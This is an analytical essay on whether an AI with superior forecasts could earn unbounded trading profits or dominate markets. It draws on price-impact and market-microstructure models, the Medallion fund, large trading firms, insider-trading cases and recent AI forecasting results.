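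This doesn't settle how much intelligence is worth, because nobody knows how much extra edge a given increase in intelligence would bring. The profit from predicting a price move is also limited by the size of the move. If a share is going to rise by 2% tomorrow, a trader who foresees half of the rise has an edge of 1%, and one who foresees all of it has an edge of 2% and makes eight times as much. Each equal gain in accuracy adds more profit than the last until the forecast is perfect, after which better forecasting of tomorrow's price can't add anything.

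A trader also needs enough capital to use a larger edge. The $12 million profit requires $3.5 billion of buying power. With only $35 million, an AI with an edge of 1% could make about $330,000 on the trade. That is 28 times what it would make with an edge of 0.1%, well short of the 1,000-fold increase possible with enough capital. If impact is closer to proportional to trade size for well-informed traders, as Bonart's theory implies, profit would grow at a rate closer to the square of the edge than the cube.

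### Who pays for the profit

The square-root law describes how prices respond to orders, but it doesn't explain why anyone would keep selling to a trader who knows more than they do. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built the standard model of this problem. It has an insider, who knows exactly what a share will be worth at the end of the day; noise traders, who trade for reasons other than superior information, such as needing cash; and market makers, who compete to fill everyone's orders. In the simplest version, trading happens once:

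1. Everyone knows the opening price, p₀, and the standard deviation of the share's final value around it, σ_v. Only the insider knows the final value, v.
2. The insider chooses how many shares to order, x. The noise traders order a random number, u, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ_u.
3. The market makers see only the total, x + u. They set the price equal to the share's expected value given that total, and everyone trades at that price.

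Kyle finds an equilibrium in which the price is a linear function of the total order: p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ measures price impact. Since the noise traders' orders average zero, the insider expects to make v − p₀ − λx on each share, and maximizes expected profit by ordering (v − p₀)/(2λ) shares. On average, this order moves the price halfway to its true value. The market makers anticipate the insider's strategy, and competition forces them to set λ where they break even, at σ_v/(2σ_u). *Informed Trading model with quantum walks* (2026) gives the rest of the algebra. For a given v, the insider expects to make (v − p₀)²/(4λ), which averages σ_vσ_u/2 over all values of v.

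Suppose a share opens at $100, σ_v is $5, and σ_u is one million shares. The slope is then $2.50 per million shares. An insider who knows the share is worth $105 buys one million shares. On average, this raises the price to $102.50 and earns the insider $2.5 million.

Even though the insider's knowledge is perfect, the profit is proportional to the amount of noise trading. With twice as much noise trading, the insider trades twice as much at the same prices and makes twice the profit. If σ_u were only 1,000 shares, the same knowledge would be worth $2,500. The market makers break even, so the insider's profit equals the noise traders' losses. When the market makers see an order for a million shares, they can't tell whether it comes from someone who knows something or someone investing a bonus, so they set a price between what the two cases would justify. Without noise traders, the order would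 reveal what the insider knew, and the price would jump to $105 before the insider could buy any shares for less.

### Why the insider trades slowly

Kyle then allows continuous trading throughout the day, which doubles the insider's expected profit to σ_vσ_u, or $5 million in the example. Half of this comes from the gap between the opening price and the true value. The other half comes from the noise traders' random orders, which keep pushing the price up and down. Even an insider who knew that the share was worth exactly its opening price of $100 could expect to make $2.5 million by buying whenever these orders pushed the price below $100 and selling whenever they pushed it above.

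The insider's trades reveal its information at a steady rate, and the price reaches the true value only at the close. If market makers expected the insider to do nearly all of its trading in the morning, they would move the price sharply in response to morning orders and treat afternoon orders as mostly noise. The insider would then do better to wait for the afternoon, when its trades would hardly affect the price. But if market makers expected it to wait, it would do better to trade early. The outcome is stable only if price impact stays the same all day, so that the insider has no reason to hurry or delay.

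Kyle notes that the insider's trading volume is small, in a sense, compared with that of the noise traders, who cause the price's minute-to-minute movements. But noise traders' orders tend to cancel out, while the insider keeps pushing the price towards the same value, so the insider determines where it ends up. A superior AI could likewise set a market's closing prices, which is one form of dominance, without doing much of the trading. It could not choose those prices freely, since it makes money only by moving them towards the asset's true value.

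### How the two models compare

The evidence on large orders doesn't fit Kyle's model, in which price impact is permanent and proportional to order size. But *The Market Impact Puzzle* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2020) warns that this evidence may understate the cost of trading, because traders tend to cancel orders that become expensive and finish the cheap ones. Maitrier and Bouchaud note that only a minority of trades appear to be informed.

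But the case for a ceiling on profit doesn't depend on the shape of the impact curve. Someone has to lose what the insider gains, and the square-root formula also makes profit proportional to how much other people trade, through V.

The models differ more on how profit grows with accuracy. In Kyle's model, market makers know how well informed the insider is likely to be. If σ_v doubles, they double the price impact, so the insider's average profit only doubles. Under the square-root formula, it would rise eightfold. Which result applies depends on whether the market has adjusted to the forecaster.

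A newcomer could earn much more before market makers made that adjustment. Suppose the market makers in the single-auction example believed the insider's information was typically worth $1 a share instead of $5. They would set the slope at $0.50 per million shares. An AI that knew the share was worth $105 would buy five million shares and make $12.5 million, five times what it could make if they knew the typical value was $5. It would keep this advantage until they noticed their losses and raised the price impact or stopped trading with it.

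### The drug trial

We can apply both models to the example from the online discussion, in which an AI works out the result of a drug trial before other traders do. The share trades at $10 and will be worth $20 when the company announces the trial's success. Suppose five million shares trade each day, σ is 5%, and the announcement is ten trading days away. Suppose also that other traders think success and failure are equally likely, and that failure would make the shares worthless.

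The edge is 100%, and the square-root formula puts the best order at 567 days' volume, more than two years of trading. The formula is meaningless at that size, but the figure shows that the news would come out long before the AI's buying had closed the gap in price. If the AI limited itself to a tenth of daily volume for ten days, it could buy about five million shares. The formula then gives a price of $10.42 on the eve of the announcement and an average purchase price of $10.28. The profit would be about $49 million, after losing only $1.4 million to price impact. Continued buying would eventually push the price to $20, as the sceptic said, but the AI would have raised it by only 42 cents when the news came out.

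For an edge this large, profit is roughly the edge multiplied by the number of shares the AI can get in time, so it no longer grows with the cube of the edge. In the earlier example of a share with $10 billion of daily trading, this happens at a much smaller edge. If the edge is more than about 1.7%, a trader who can take 10% of the volume for ten days runs out of time before reaching the most profitable size.

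Kyle's model gives a much lower profit. To estimate the noise, suppose the 50 million shares traded over the ten days consist of 2,500 orders of 20,000 shares each, in random directions. Purchases and sales would then typically differ by about 50 orders, or a million shares. With σ_v at $10, the AI could expect to make $10 million, and the price would reach $20 just before the announcement. Kyle assumes a bell curve of possible values, so these figures are approximate for a trial that either succeeds or fails. The profit is lower because the market makers know that somebody has the result and treat every imbalance in the orders as a clue to it.

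A real case looks more like the square-root calculation. Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at a division of the hedge fund SAC Capital, learned from a doctor involved in the trial of an Alzheimer's drug that the full results would disappoint investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the trades in its *Amended Complaint* (2013). SAC and its affiliate owned about 10.5 million securities in the drug company Elan, worth roughly $34.80 each. In the seven trading days before the July 2008 announcement, they sold all of these and bet against the company by selling millions more short. Together, these sales came to more than 15 million securities, over a fifth of all trading in Elan. They sold the first 10.5 million at an average of $34.21, using algorithms and dark pools, which are private trading venues that don't display orders.

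Elan closed at $33.75 just before the announcement and at $19.63 the next day. Despite all this selling, the price had moved only about 7% of the way to its new level before the news. SAC sold a fifth of the volume for seven days, or 1.4 days' volume. The square-root law predicts that selling this much moves the price by about one day's volatility. The price actually fell 3%, which is roughly what one might expect for a drug company, although other traders and other news also affected it. Even if SAC's selling caused the whole 3% fall, the square-root law implies that SAC would have had to sell about 300 days' volume to push the price down to $19.63 by itself.

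The funds made or avoided losing about $275 million, including on similar trades in Elan's partner Wyeth. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York called this the most lucrative insider trading scheme ever charged (*SAC Capital Portfolio Manager Mathew Martoma Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court*). Martoma received a nine-year prison sentence.

Most people who trade illegally on inside information make far less. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's *Legal Risk and Insider Trading* examines 530 SEC investigations of trades from 1995 to 2018. Tips about mergers and acquisitions came before an average price change of 49%, but the median profit per trader, across all kinds of tips, was $95,109. By the time the insiders stopped trading, prices had on average moved no more than 40% of the way to where the news would take them. Kyle's model implies 50% with a single auction and 100%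 with continuous trading. Fear of prosecution explains part of the gap. When a 2014 court ruling made some insider trading harder to prosecute, the people it affected most traded more.

*Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) argues that an illegal insider should worry much more about prosecution than about price impact. With enough noise traders to hide among, the insider can make price impact very small, but the legal risk remains. An AI that inferred the same information from data it was allowed to use would face less legal risk, so it could start buying as soon as it was confident and take a larger share of the trading than the insider would dare to, as long as other traders didn't work out why it was buying.

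## Whether profits from many markets can compound into dominance

Even a trader with perfect information can earn only a limited amount from one mispriced share. But an AI could look for mispricings in thousands of shares, bonds, currencies and commodities at once, keep each trade too small to move the price much, and use the profits to make more trades. This objection to a natural cap is harder to answer than most, because it accepts that each opportunity is limited and assumes only that there are many.

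### Many small bets

Suppose a trader wins or loses $1 on each bet and is right 50.75% of the time. *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches … Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that a former head of the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies gave this as the success rate of its Medallion fund over millions of trades. On 100 bets, the trader makes $1.50 on average, but luck typically moves the result by about $10, so the trader loses money about 40% of the time. On a million independent bets, the average profit is $15,000 and luck typically moves it by only $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible.

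Fund managers measure this kind of reliability with the *information ratio*, the average yearly profit from a manager's forecasts divided by the standard deviation of that profit. Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management" says that

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets a year),

where skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For even-money bets, skill is the share of wins minus the share of losses, or 0.015 in the example. A million bets a year gives an information ratio of 15. A forecaster with ten times as much skill would need only 10,000 bets to match it.

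Reliable profits also make it easier to borrow. Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a history of Renaissance, told Whyte that "ample and cheap leverage" was an overlooked key to Medallion's success, and that the fund got it through consistent returns. An AI that makes enough independent bets could therefore start with little money of its own.

### Bets that fail together

The square root in Grinold's law applies only to independent bets. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, N bets reduce risk only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones would, which is never more than 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 1%, a million bets are only as good as 100 independent ones, and the information ratio in the example falls from 15 to 0.15.

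A trader can remove some of the shared risk. If it buys shares in 500 companies and shorts shares in 500 similar ones, a general fall in the market costs it little. Errors in its own forecasts are harder to remove. An AI that used one model for everything might misjudge how higher interest rates affect all thousand companies, and might not discover that these bets were related until they all lost money.

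Jane Street, a trading firm that handles thousands of trades within milliseconds, went about a decade without a losing month before it lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026. According to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026), part of the loss came from bets on Asian shares and part from the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI companies. A Jane Street partner wrote in an internal note that the firm's short-term trading seemed more profitable than ever. Thousands of reliable small trades did not protect the firm from a few large positions that lost money in the same month.

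### How much money breadth adds

A high information ratio makes profits dependable, but price impact still limits their size. Under the square-root law, the most a trader can earn from a mispricing is proportional to the asset's daily volume. If an AI had the same edge in every stock, and all stocks were equally volatile, its total profit would depend on total trading volume, however many stocks that volume was spread across.

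Suppose investors trade $1 trillion a day, roughly the recent total for US-listed shares and funds. With a daily volatility of 2% and c at 0.84, as before, the formula gives these figures:

| Edge in every share, every day | Profit per day | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.2 million | $300 million |
| 0.5% | $148 million | $37 billion |
| 1% | $1.2 billion | $300 billion |

The price impact of closing the positions cuts these profits to a quarter of their size, or about $9 billion a year in the middle row. The last row requires the AI's purchases to make up 35% of all trading, far outside the tested range.

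Even the middle row assumes unusually accurate predictions. A daily volatility of 2%, as the Tokyo survey measures it, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.25%. To have an edge of 0.5% in every share, the AI would have to predict the direction of each day's move correctly about 65% of the time. It would also need a new mispricing of that size in every share each morning.

Trading more often lets an AI make more bets, but it can reduce total profit. Over a hundredth of a day, a price typically moves a tenth as far as it does over a whole day. If an AI predicted these short moves as well as daily ones, relative to their size, it could trade the same total amount each day but would earn a tenth as much on each dollar. Its profit would be 90% lower, even though its information ratio would be ten times higher. Fast strategies can therefore be extremely reliable and still too small to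 matter much to an AI trying to make trillions of dollars.

Slow bets can make large profits, but they can't be repeated quickly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term interest rates would be much higher, because people who expect to become far richer, or to die, have less reason to save. Using rates from the end of 2022, they estimate that if the market was wrong, betting on higher rates could earn about $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. But that bet could take years to pay off, and a trader might run out of money first. The hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell much of its share portfolio in July 2026, after its AI bets fell and lenders demanded more collateral.

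### Two per cent a day

The LessWrong commenter who thought an AGI might make 2% a day did not say how long it could keep this up. A year has about 252 trading days. The table shows how $1 million would grow if the AI reinvested everything, first without any limit and then with a ceiling on its daily profit in dollars:

| After | No ceiling | Ceiling of $100 million a day | Ceiling of $10 million a day |
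|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $147 million | $147 million | $147 million |
| 2 years | $21.6 billion | $12.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 3 years | $3.2 trillion | $37.6 billion | $4.9 billion |

The lower ceiling makes no difference until the AI has $500 million, since 2% of that is $10 million. After that, the AI gains $10 million a day, or about $2.5 billion a year, however much money it has, so its money grows linearly instead of exponentially. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the switch to linear growth by only 116 trading days, or less than six months, because that is how long money growing by 2% a day takes to increase tenfold.

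Without a ceiling, the figures soon become impossible. An AI with $3.2 trillion would have to make $63 billion a day, or six cents on every dollar traded in the US stock market. Less than seven months later it would have more than $51 trillion, the value that Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, give for the whole US stock market at the end of 2020.

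The first year is much less absurd. At 2% a day, the AI needs to make $20,000 on the first day, when it has $1 million, and only about $3 million a day by the end of the year. The commenter's figure could be right for a small account, but that would be almost no evidence that a large one could earn the same return.

The ceiling on profit could rise if people traded more, new markets opened, or the AI became more accurate. Once larger positions stopped adding profit, the AI could keep growing by spending its profits on computing power and data to improve its forecasts. Since profit grows with the cube of the edge, a 26% larger edge would double the ceiling. A hedge fund consultant quoted by Whyte describes fast trading as a technology business that needs only modest capital, where firms gain an edge by spending more on researchers, computers and data. Nobody knows how much extra edge a billion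 dollars of computing would buy, and the returns must end once the forecasts can't be improved further.

### Market selection

Economists have a more general argument that wealth should flow to the best forecaster. Lawrence Blume and David Easley developed it for *complete* markets, which offer a contract on every possible outcome, with no trading costs. A simple version uses bettors who follow a rule based on the work of John Kelly, a physicist who studied how to make a gambler's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. In each round, an event either happens or doesn't:

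1. Each bettor divides all of their wealth between a contract that pays $1 if the event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, in proportion to the probabilities they assign.
2. The price of each contract settles at the average of these probabilities, weighted by the bettors' wealth.
3. The winning contracts pay out, and everyone bets again.

After each round, the ratio of any two bettors' wealth changes by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Suppose the true probability is 60%, the AI knows this, and everyone else believes 50%. When the event happens, the AI's wealth relative to everyone else's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it doesn't, the factor is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The average growth rate is

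0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2% a round. An AI that began with a thousandth of all wealth would typically own half of it after about 340 rounds.

This rate measures how much closer the AI's probabilities are to the truth than everyone else's. If the true probability were 51% instead of 60%, the AI would need about 34,500 rounds, which would take about seven weeks if it could make 1,000 independent bets of this kind each trading day. Breadth and market selection together therefore make a strong case for dominance, at least in a market like this one.

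Prices in the model do move against the AI. By the time it owns half of the wealth, the price of the contract on the 60% event has risen from 50 cents to 55. The AI's share of the wealth keeps growing anyway, because everyone else still stakes everything they own in every round.

In real markets, most owners of shares and bonds don't trade on a given day. A pension fund that keeps its shares for 20 years gives the AI few chances to take its money. In the model, the AI can also bet the same fraction of its wealth however rich it becomes, so its gains grow in proportion to its wealth. With real price impact, the most profitable trade size is a fixed dollar amount, and an AI with a hundred times as much money may not profit from buying more.

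The theory also has other conditions. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, a trader with less accurate beliefs can survive and even drive out a better forecaster. A trader who spends its profits can also fall behind a worse forecaster who saves. And if the other traders learn the right probabilities quickly enough, the transfer of wealth stops. The model explains why an accurate AI would tend to gain on its rivals, but how fast it gains depends on how much money those rivals keep putting at risk.

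### The Medallion fund

Medallion is the best-known example of a strategy built from many small bets. Whyte describes it as holding thousands of short-term positions at once, some for as long as a week or two, and betting on both rises and falls. From 1988 to 2018 it made an average of about 66% a year before fees and never had a losing year. Guo and Liu calculate that at that rate, its initial $20 million would have grown to $374 trillion by the end of 2020.

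In fact, Medallion's trading profits over those 31 years came to just over $100 billion. Guo and Liu reproduce the yearly figures from Zuckerman's book, and these are the averages for three periods:

| Period | Fund size | Average profit per year | Average return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million to $3.8 billion | $0.5 billion | 53% |
| 2002–2009 | about $5.2 billion | $4.2 billion | 81% |
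| 2010–2018 | about $10 billion | $7.1 billion | 72% |

Medallion stopped compounding because Renaissance paid out the profits. *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017) explains that the fund distributes nearly all of them to stay small and nimble. (Rekenthaler gives its size as $3.5 billion, which conflicts with Zuckerman's figure of $10 billion for the same year.) Renaissance closed Medallion to new outside money in 1993 and later cashed out the remaining outside investors. Accounting for the payouts, Guo and Liu estimate that the original investment grew by 31.8% a year before fees.

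From 2010 to 2018, Medallion's total profits grew roughly in a straight line, as they would under a fixed ceiling. But Renaissance chose the cap, so we can't see what a $20 billion Medallion would have earned. When the fund doubled from about $5 billion to $10 billion, its average return fell only from 81% to 72%. That is weak evidence that it still had room to grow, because the average return is a poor guide to the return on an extra dollar, which is zero once a trade has reached its most profitable size.

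Renaissance's other funds, which accept outside investors and use different strategies, are better evidence of a limit. Medallion made 76% in 2018. That year, Whyte reports, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund made 8.5% and another of the outside funds made 3.2%. The equities fund held nearly $36 billion at the beginning of 2020 and later shrank to just under $20 billion, according to Institutional Investor. *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025) reports that the fund was up only 2.34% for 2025 by the end of November. Renaissance would have earned very large fees if it could have run these billions as successfully as Medallion. Its staff may keep the best trades for Medallion, which they own, but they would not need to if there were enough good trades for all the funds.

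Joseph Chen and colleagues found in 2004 that larger funds also earned lower returns among ordinary US mutual funds, especially if they invested in small companies, whose shares are harder to trade. This is what one would expect from price impact and from Berk and Green's model of fund managers. Ľuboš Pástor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor later found stronger evidence that a fund's returns fall as the industry grows than that they fall as the fund itself grows. An AI's profits could therefore depend as much on how many rivals were trading on the same mispricings as on its own size.

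### The largest trading firms

Some trading firms now make far more than Medallion's $7 billion a year. Sen, reporting for Reuters in April 2026, puts Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue at $39.6 billion, more than the bank JPMorgan Chase's $35.8 billion. Citadel Securities made about $12.2 billion and Hudson River Trading about $12.3 billion. All three trading firms are market makers. Jane Street's figure overstates what it made from trading because it includes gains on its stakes in private companies such as the AI developer Anthropic.

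These revenues have grown quickly. By mid-August 2026, Jane Street had made more than $40 billion that year, even after its July loss. Hudson River made $11.4 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Hedgeweek attributes the favourable conditions to the war in Iran and sharp swings in technology shares. If a trader's accuracy stays the same relative to the size of price moves, larger moves raise the limit on its profits, so a limit estimated in a quiet year can be much too low for a turbulent one.

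Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) puts the combined revenue of non-bank trading firms at $114 billion in 2025, up 45% in a year. If the two figures are comparable, Jane Street took about a third of this. An AI that did as well would be close to dominance in the sense of taking a very large share of trading profit, but it would be far from controlling the assets. Jane Street's 2025 revenue was less than 0.1% of the value of the US stock market in 2020. Even if the firm had no costs and could buy at unchanged prices, it would need about 13 years of such revenue to buy 1% of that market.

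Jane Street's 2025 revenue works out at about $157 million per trading day, which is a 2% return on $7.9 billion. An AI that earned as much as Jane Street could therefore keep growing at 2% a day until it had about $8 billion. Starting from $1 million, it would reach that amount in less than two years, and its growth rate would then fall. It would be one of the most profitable traders in the world but still a small owner of assets.

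### How good AI traders are now

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best humans. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on the institute's own test of AI against people with exceptional forecasting records.

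A trader, however, has to beat the market price. If an AI correctly gives a merger a 70% chance of going through, and the shares already reflect a 70% chance, the forecast is worth nothing. It is worth something if the shares reflect only 60%, but the AI must then decide whether it knows more than the people who set that price. On ForecastBench, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Predicting share prices is harder still, because the trader must also judge how other investors will react to the event. A company's shares can fall after it announces record profits if investors had expected even more.

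There is some evidence that AI does relatively well in finance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, reports that a bot from the startup Preseen beat every human in a Metaculus tournament of financial questions. FutureSearch, another startup, was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's overall direction, although the post notes that this could be luck.

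AI has earned lower returns when it has had billions of dollars to invest. The hedge fund firm Bridgewater runs a fund that relies mainly on machine learning to make decisions. According to Fortune (2026), the fund has raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025. Bridgewater's flagship fund gained 34% that year, and a fund at AQR, a rival that also trades using mathematical models, gained 19.6%. One year is too short to rank these funds, since they take different risks, but 11% a year is far below 2% a day. The revenues of Jane Street and Hudson River may be a better guide to what AI can earn at scale, since both firms invest heavily in computing, but outsiders can't tell how much of that revenue comes from AI.

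The most striking result in the Astral Codex Ten post comes from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Preseen's AI turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months, an average gain of more than 5% a day. It didn't need to beat the price on every question, because a trader can skip markets where the price looks right. A skilled human might need hours to find and analyse one mispriced bet, and could then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

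If the AI had kept growing at the same rate for another seven months, it would have had about $114 billion, as much as all the non-bank trading firms together made in 2025. When asked, Preseen's founder said the AI could not repeat its earlier growth, because it had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left.

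## How other traders respond to a superior one

Other traders would react to a trader with much better forecasts, even if they had no similar AI. The market makers who fill its orders would charge more, and some investors might stop trading. Funds that noticed its buying could bet against it, copy it or wait for it to run short of cash.

### Wider spreads

A market maker loses money whenever it trades with someone who knows more than it does, and it must recover those losses from customers who don't. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how wide a spread this requires. In their example, a share will be worth either $1 or $11. Suppose both values are equally likely, so it is worth $6 on average. Customers arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one share. Some know the true value, and the rest buy or sell at random. The market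 maker can't tell them apart, and competition drives its expected profit to zero.

If 10% of customers are informed, the market maker breaks even by buying at $5.50 and selling at $6.50. Of every 100 customers, an average of 50 buy, and five of them are informed. The market maker loses $4.50 to each of those five, who buy only when the share is worth $11. It makes an average of 50 cents on each of the other 45, so its gains and losses both come to $22.50.

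In general, if a fraction α of customers are informed, the market maker buys at 6 − 5α dollars and sells at 6 + 5α:

| Informed customers | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Spread | Informed customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.95 | $6.05 | $0.10 | $4.95 |
| 10% | $5.50 | $6.50 | $1.00 | $4.50 |
| 30% | $4.50 | $7.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| 60% | $3.00 | $9.00 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
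| 90% | $1.50 | $10.50 | $9.00 | $0.50 |

As an AI did more of the trading in a stock, the market would move down the rows of this table and the AI would make less on each trade. This would happen even if the market maker didn't identify the AI, as long as it noticed that prices tended to rise after its own sales and fall after its own purchases.

The spread narrows again as trading reveals what the informed customers know. After a customer buys at $6.50, the market maker thinks the share is worth $6.50 on average and sets its next prices around that figure. If 10% of customers are informed, the market maker needs about 150 trades to become 95% sure of the true value. If 20% are informed, the spread starts twice as wide, but the market maker needs only about 40 trades. A single discovery by an AI would therefore widen spreads only for a while, though an AI that made new discoveries every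 day could keep them wide.

### Markets that close

In the example so far, uninformed customers trade at any price, so the market maker can always find a spread wide enough to break even. Glosten and Milgrom also consider customers who care about the price. Suppose the $11 value has a probability of only 20%, so the share is worth $3 on average. Uninformed buyers differ in how much they want it, and none will pay more than $6. If 30% of customers are informed and the market maker charges $4.50, then out of 1,000 customers, 60 informed buyers cost it $390 and 175 uninformed buyers bring in about $263, for a net loss of about $127. If it raises the price to $5, it loses less to the informed buyers, but a third of the uninformed ones leave, and the net loss is still about $127. Even at the best possible price it loses about $120, so it stops selling.

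A market that closes this way tends to stay closed, because informed customers' knowledge gets into the price through trading. Without trades, the market maker knows no more than before. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that trading resumes only when the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way.

Bhattacharya and Spiegel (1991), in *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns*, reach a similar result for a single insider who trades with cautious outsiders. The insider may want to sell because she has bad news, or because she owns too much of one company and wants to reduce her risk. Outsiders will buy from her if her need to reduce risk is strong enough, but they refuse to trade with her at all when her information outweighs that need. Bhattacharya and Spiegel prove that this holds for every feasible trading strategy in their model.

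Other traders would expect to lose to an AI that traded only when it knew something they didn't, so they would have a reason to avoid it. The insider in Kyle's model doesn't face this problem because the noise traders never stop trading. Real markets include both people who have to trade and people who can leave. Someone who needs cash for a house will sell even at a poor price, while a hedge fund that keeps losing to an unknown rival can move its money elsewhere. An AI's success would drive away the professionals first, and its profits would increasingly depend on people who had to trade. The AI could also disguise its trades by carrying out ordinary investors' orders alongside its own, which would give other traders a reason to keep dealing with it.

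### What is left when prices are accurate

A superior trader also makes prices more accurate, which reduces what anyone can earn from research. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* models how accurate prices can become when traders must pay for information. Any trader can pay to learn the knowable part of an asset's return. Traders who don't pay can infer some of this information from the price, but not all of it, because random changes in the asset's supply also affect the price. As more traders pay, the price reveals more, and paying becomes less worthwhile. The market settles where informed and uninformed traders do equally well.

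At that point,

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the price and the knowable part of the return, a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of research, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by that of the unknowable part. The left-hand side measures how much of the information the price leaves out. For small costs it is roughly proportional to c, so an AI service that made research 90% cheaper for everyone would remove about 90% of the information missing from prices. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. Extra noise makes research more profitable, and just enough additional traders pay for it to make the price as accurate as before.

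Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that a market without noise has no equilibrium. The price would reveal everything informed traders know, so nobody would pay for research. But then the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by doing research. The two also expect trading to become thin when information is very cheap, because people who know the same things have less reason to trade with each other.

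The model has many small traders, any of whom can buy the same information. A single AI whose forecasts nobody else could buy would be in a better position. It could hold back some of its orders, as Kyle's insider does, so that its information entered the price gradually. Even after its trades had made a price accurate, it could profit from news that nobody else had understood yet and from noise traders who pushed the price away from its correct level. Its income would then depend on how quickly the world changed and how much other people traded for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

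The AI's influence on prices could keep growing after its profits levelled off. If other funds could see its conclusions in the price for free, they would have less reason to employ analysts. Fishman and Hagerty show that insider trading can sometimes make prices less efficient, even though traders as a group know more. An AI's mistakes could go straight into prices because few others would still be doing the research needed to spot them.

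### Betting against the AI or copying it

Some traders try to detect a metaorder while it is still under way. *Trading with market resistance and concave price impact* (De Carvalho, Ouazzani Chahdi and Szymanski, 2026) begins with two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice buys because she has a forecast. Bob distrusts it and thinks her buying has pushed the price up temporarily, so he sells and waits for the price to fall back.

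Bob's selling holds the price down while Alice is buying. If the impact of Bob's own trades follows the square-root law, he profits most by selling in proportion to the square of the temporary mispricing, so he sells four times as much when the mispricing doubles. A theorem by Durin and colleagues, which De Carvalho and colleagues use, shows that Alice's impact then also approaches the square-root law when she trades very fast. In a numerical example with more moderate speeds, the exponent was about 0.61 rather than 0.5.

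In this explanation, traders who bet against a large buyer make its purchases cheaper. But the argument is partly circular, because Bob's response depends on the square-root law that the argument is meant to explain. The Tokyo experiment with shuffled account codes is also evidence against such bets being the main cause of the law, because metaorders that nobody had planned showed the same impact.

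Bob also makes money only if he is right to distrust Alice. If she were an AI with a long record of correct forecasts, he would do better to buy when she did. *Price Continuity Rules and Insider Trading* (Dutta and Madhavan, 1993) describes how traders can follow an insider even when nobody knows who the insider is. When exchange rules limit how far the price can move from one trade to the next, the insider's information enters the price gradually, and outsiders who follow the trend "free-ride" on it.

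We can use the square-root formula to roughly estimate how much copying costs the AI. If copiers match its purchases dollar for dollar while it is still buying, each of its orders moves the price as much as an order twice the size would have. The size of its most profitable order and its maximum profit both fall by half. In the earlier example of a share with $10 billion of daily trading and an edge of 0.5%, the maximum profit falls from $1.5 million to about $740,000. If copiers buy nine times as much as the AI, it keeps only a tenth of the original profit. Copiers who buy after the AI has finished help it, because they push the price towards its forecast and it can sell to them.

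### Forced sales

Other traders can do much more damage to an AI that has borrowed heavily and has to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005) show in *Predatory Trading* that when one large trader has to sell, others have an incentive to sell too and buy the asset back later at a lower price.

In a simplified example, a share trades at $100, and every million shares sold lowers its price by $1. A fund has to sell ten million shares. If it sells them alone, the price falls to $90 and the fund receives an average of $95 a share, or $950 million. If predators learn that the fund has to sell, they can sell five million shares first, which lowers the price to $95. The fund's own sales then lower it to $85, and the fund receives only $900 million. The predators buy back their shares as the price recovers to $90. They sold at an average of $97.50 and bought at an average of $87.50, so they make $50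 million, the same amount the fund lost because they sold first.

In this example, the price temporarily falls $5 below where the fund's sales alone would have taken it. That extra drop can bankrupt a fund that would otherwise have survived, or force other funds with similar holdings to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that a trader can therefore profit from setting off another trader's crisis.

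Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, is the best-known case. It borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences between similar assets. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, many of these differences widened, and the fund began to run out of money. Other firms allegedly traded against its positions that autumn, before a group of 14 banks and brokers took it over with $3.6 billion of new capital. It is hard to tell how much of the loss these trades caused, because many firms held similar positions and had their own reasons to sell.

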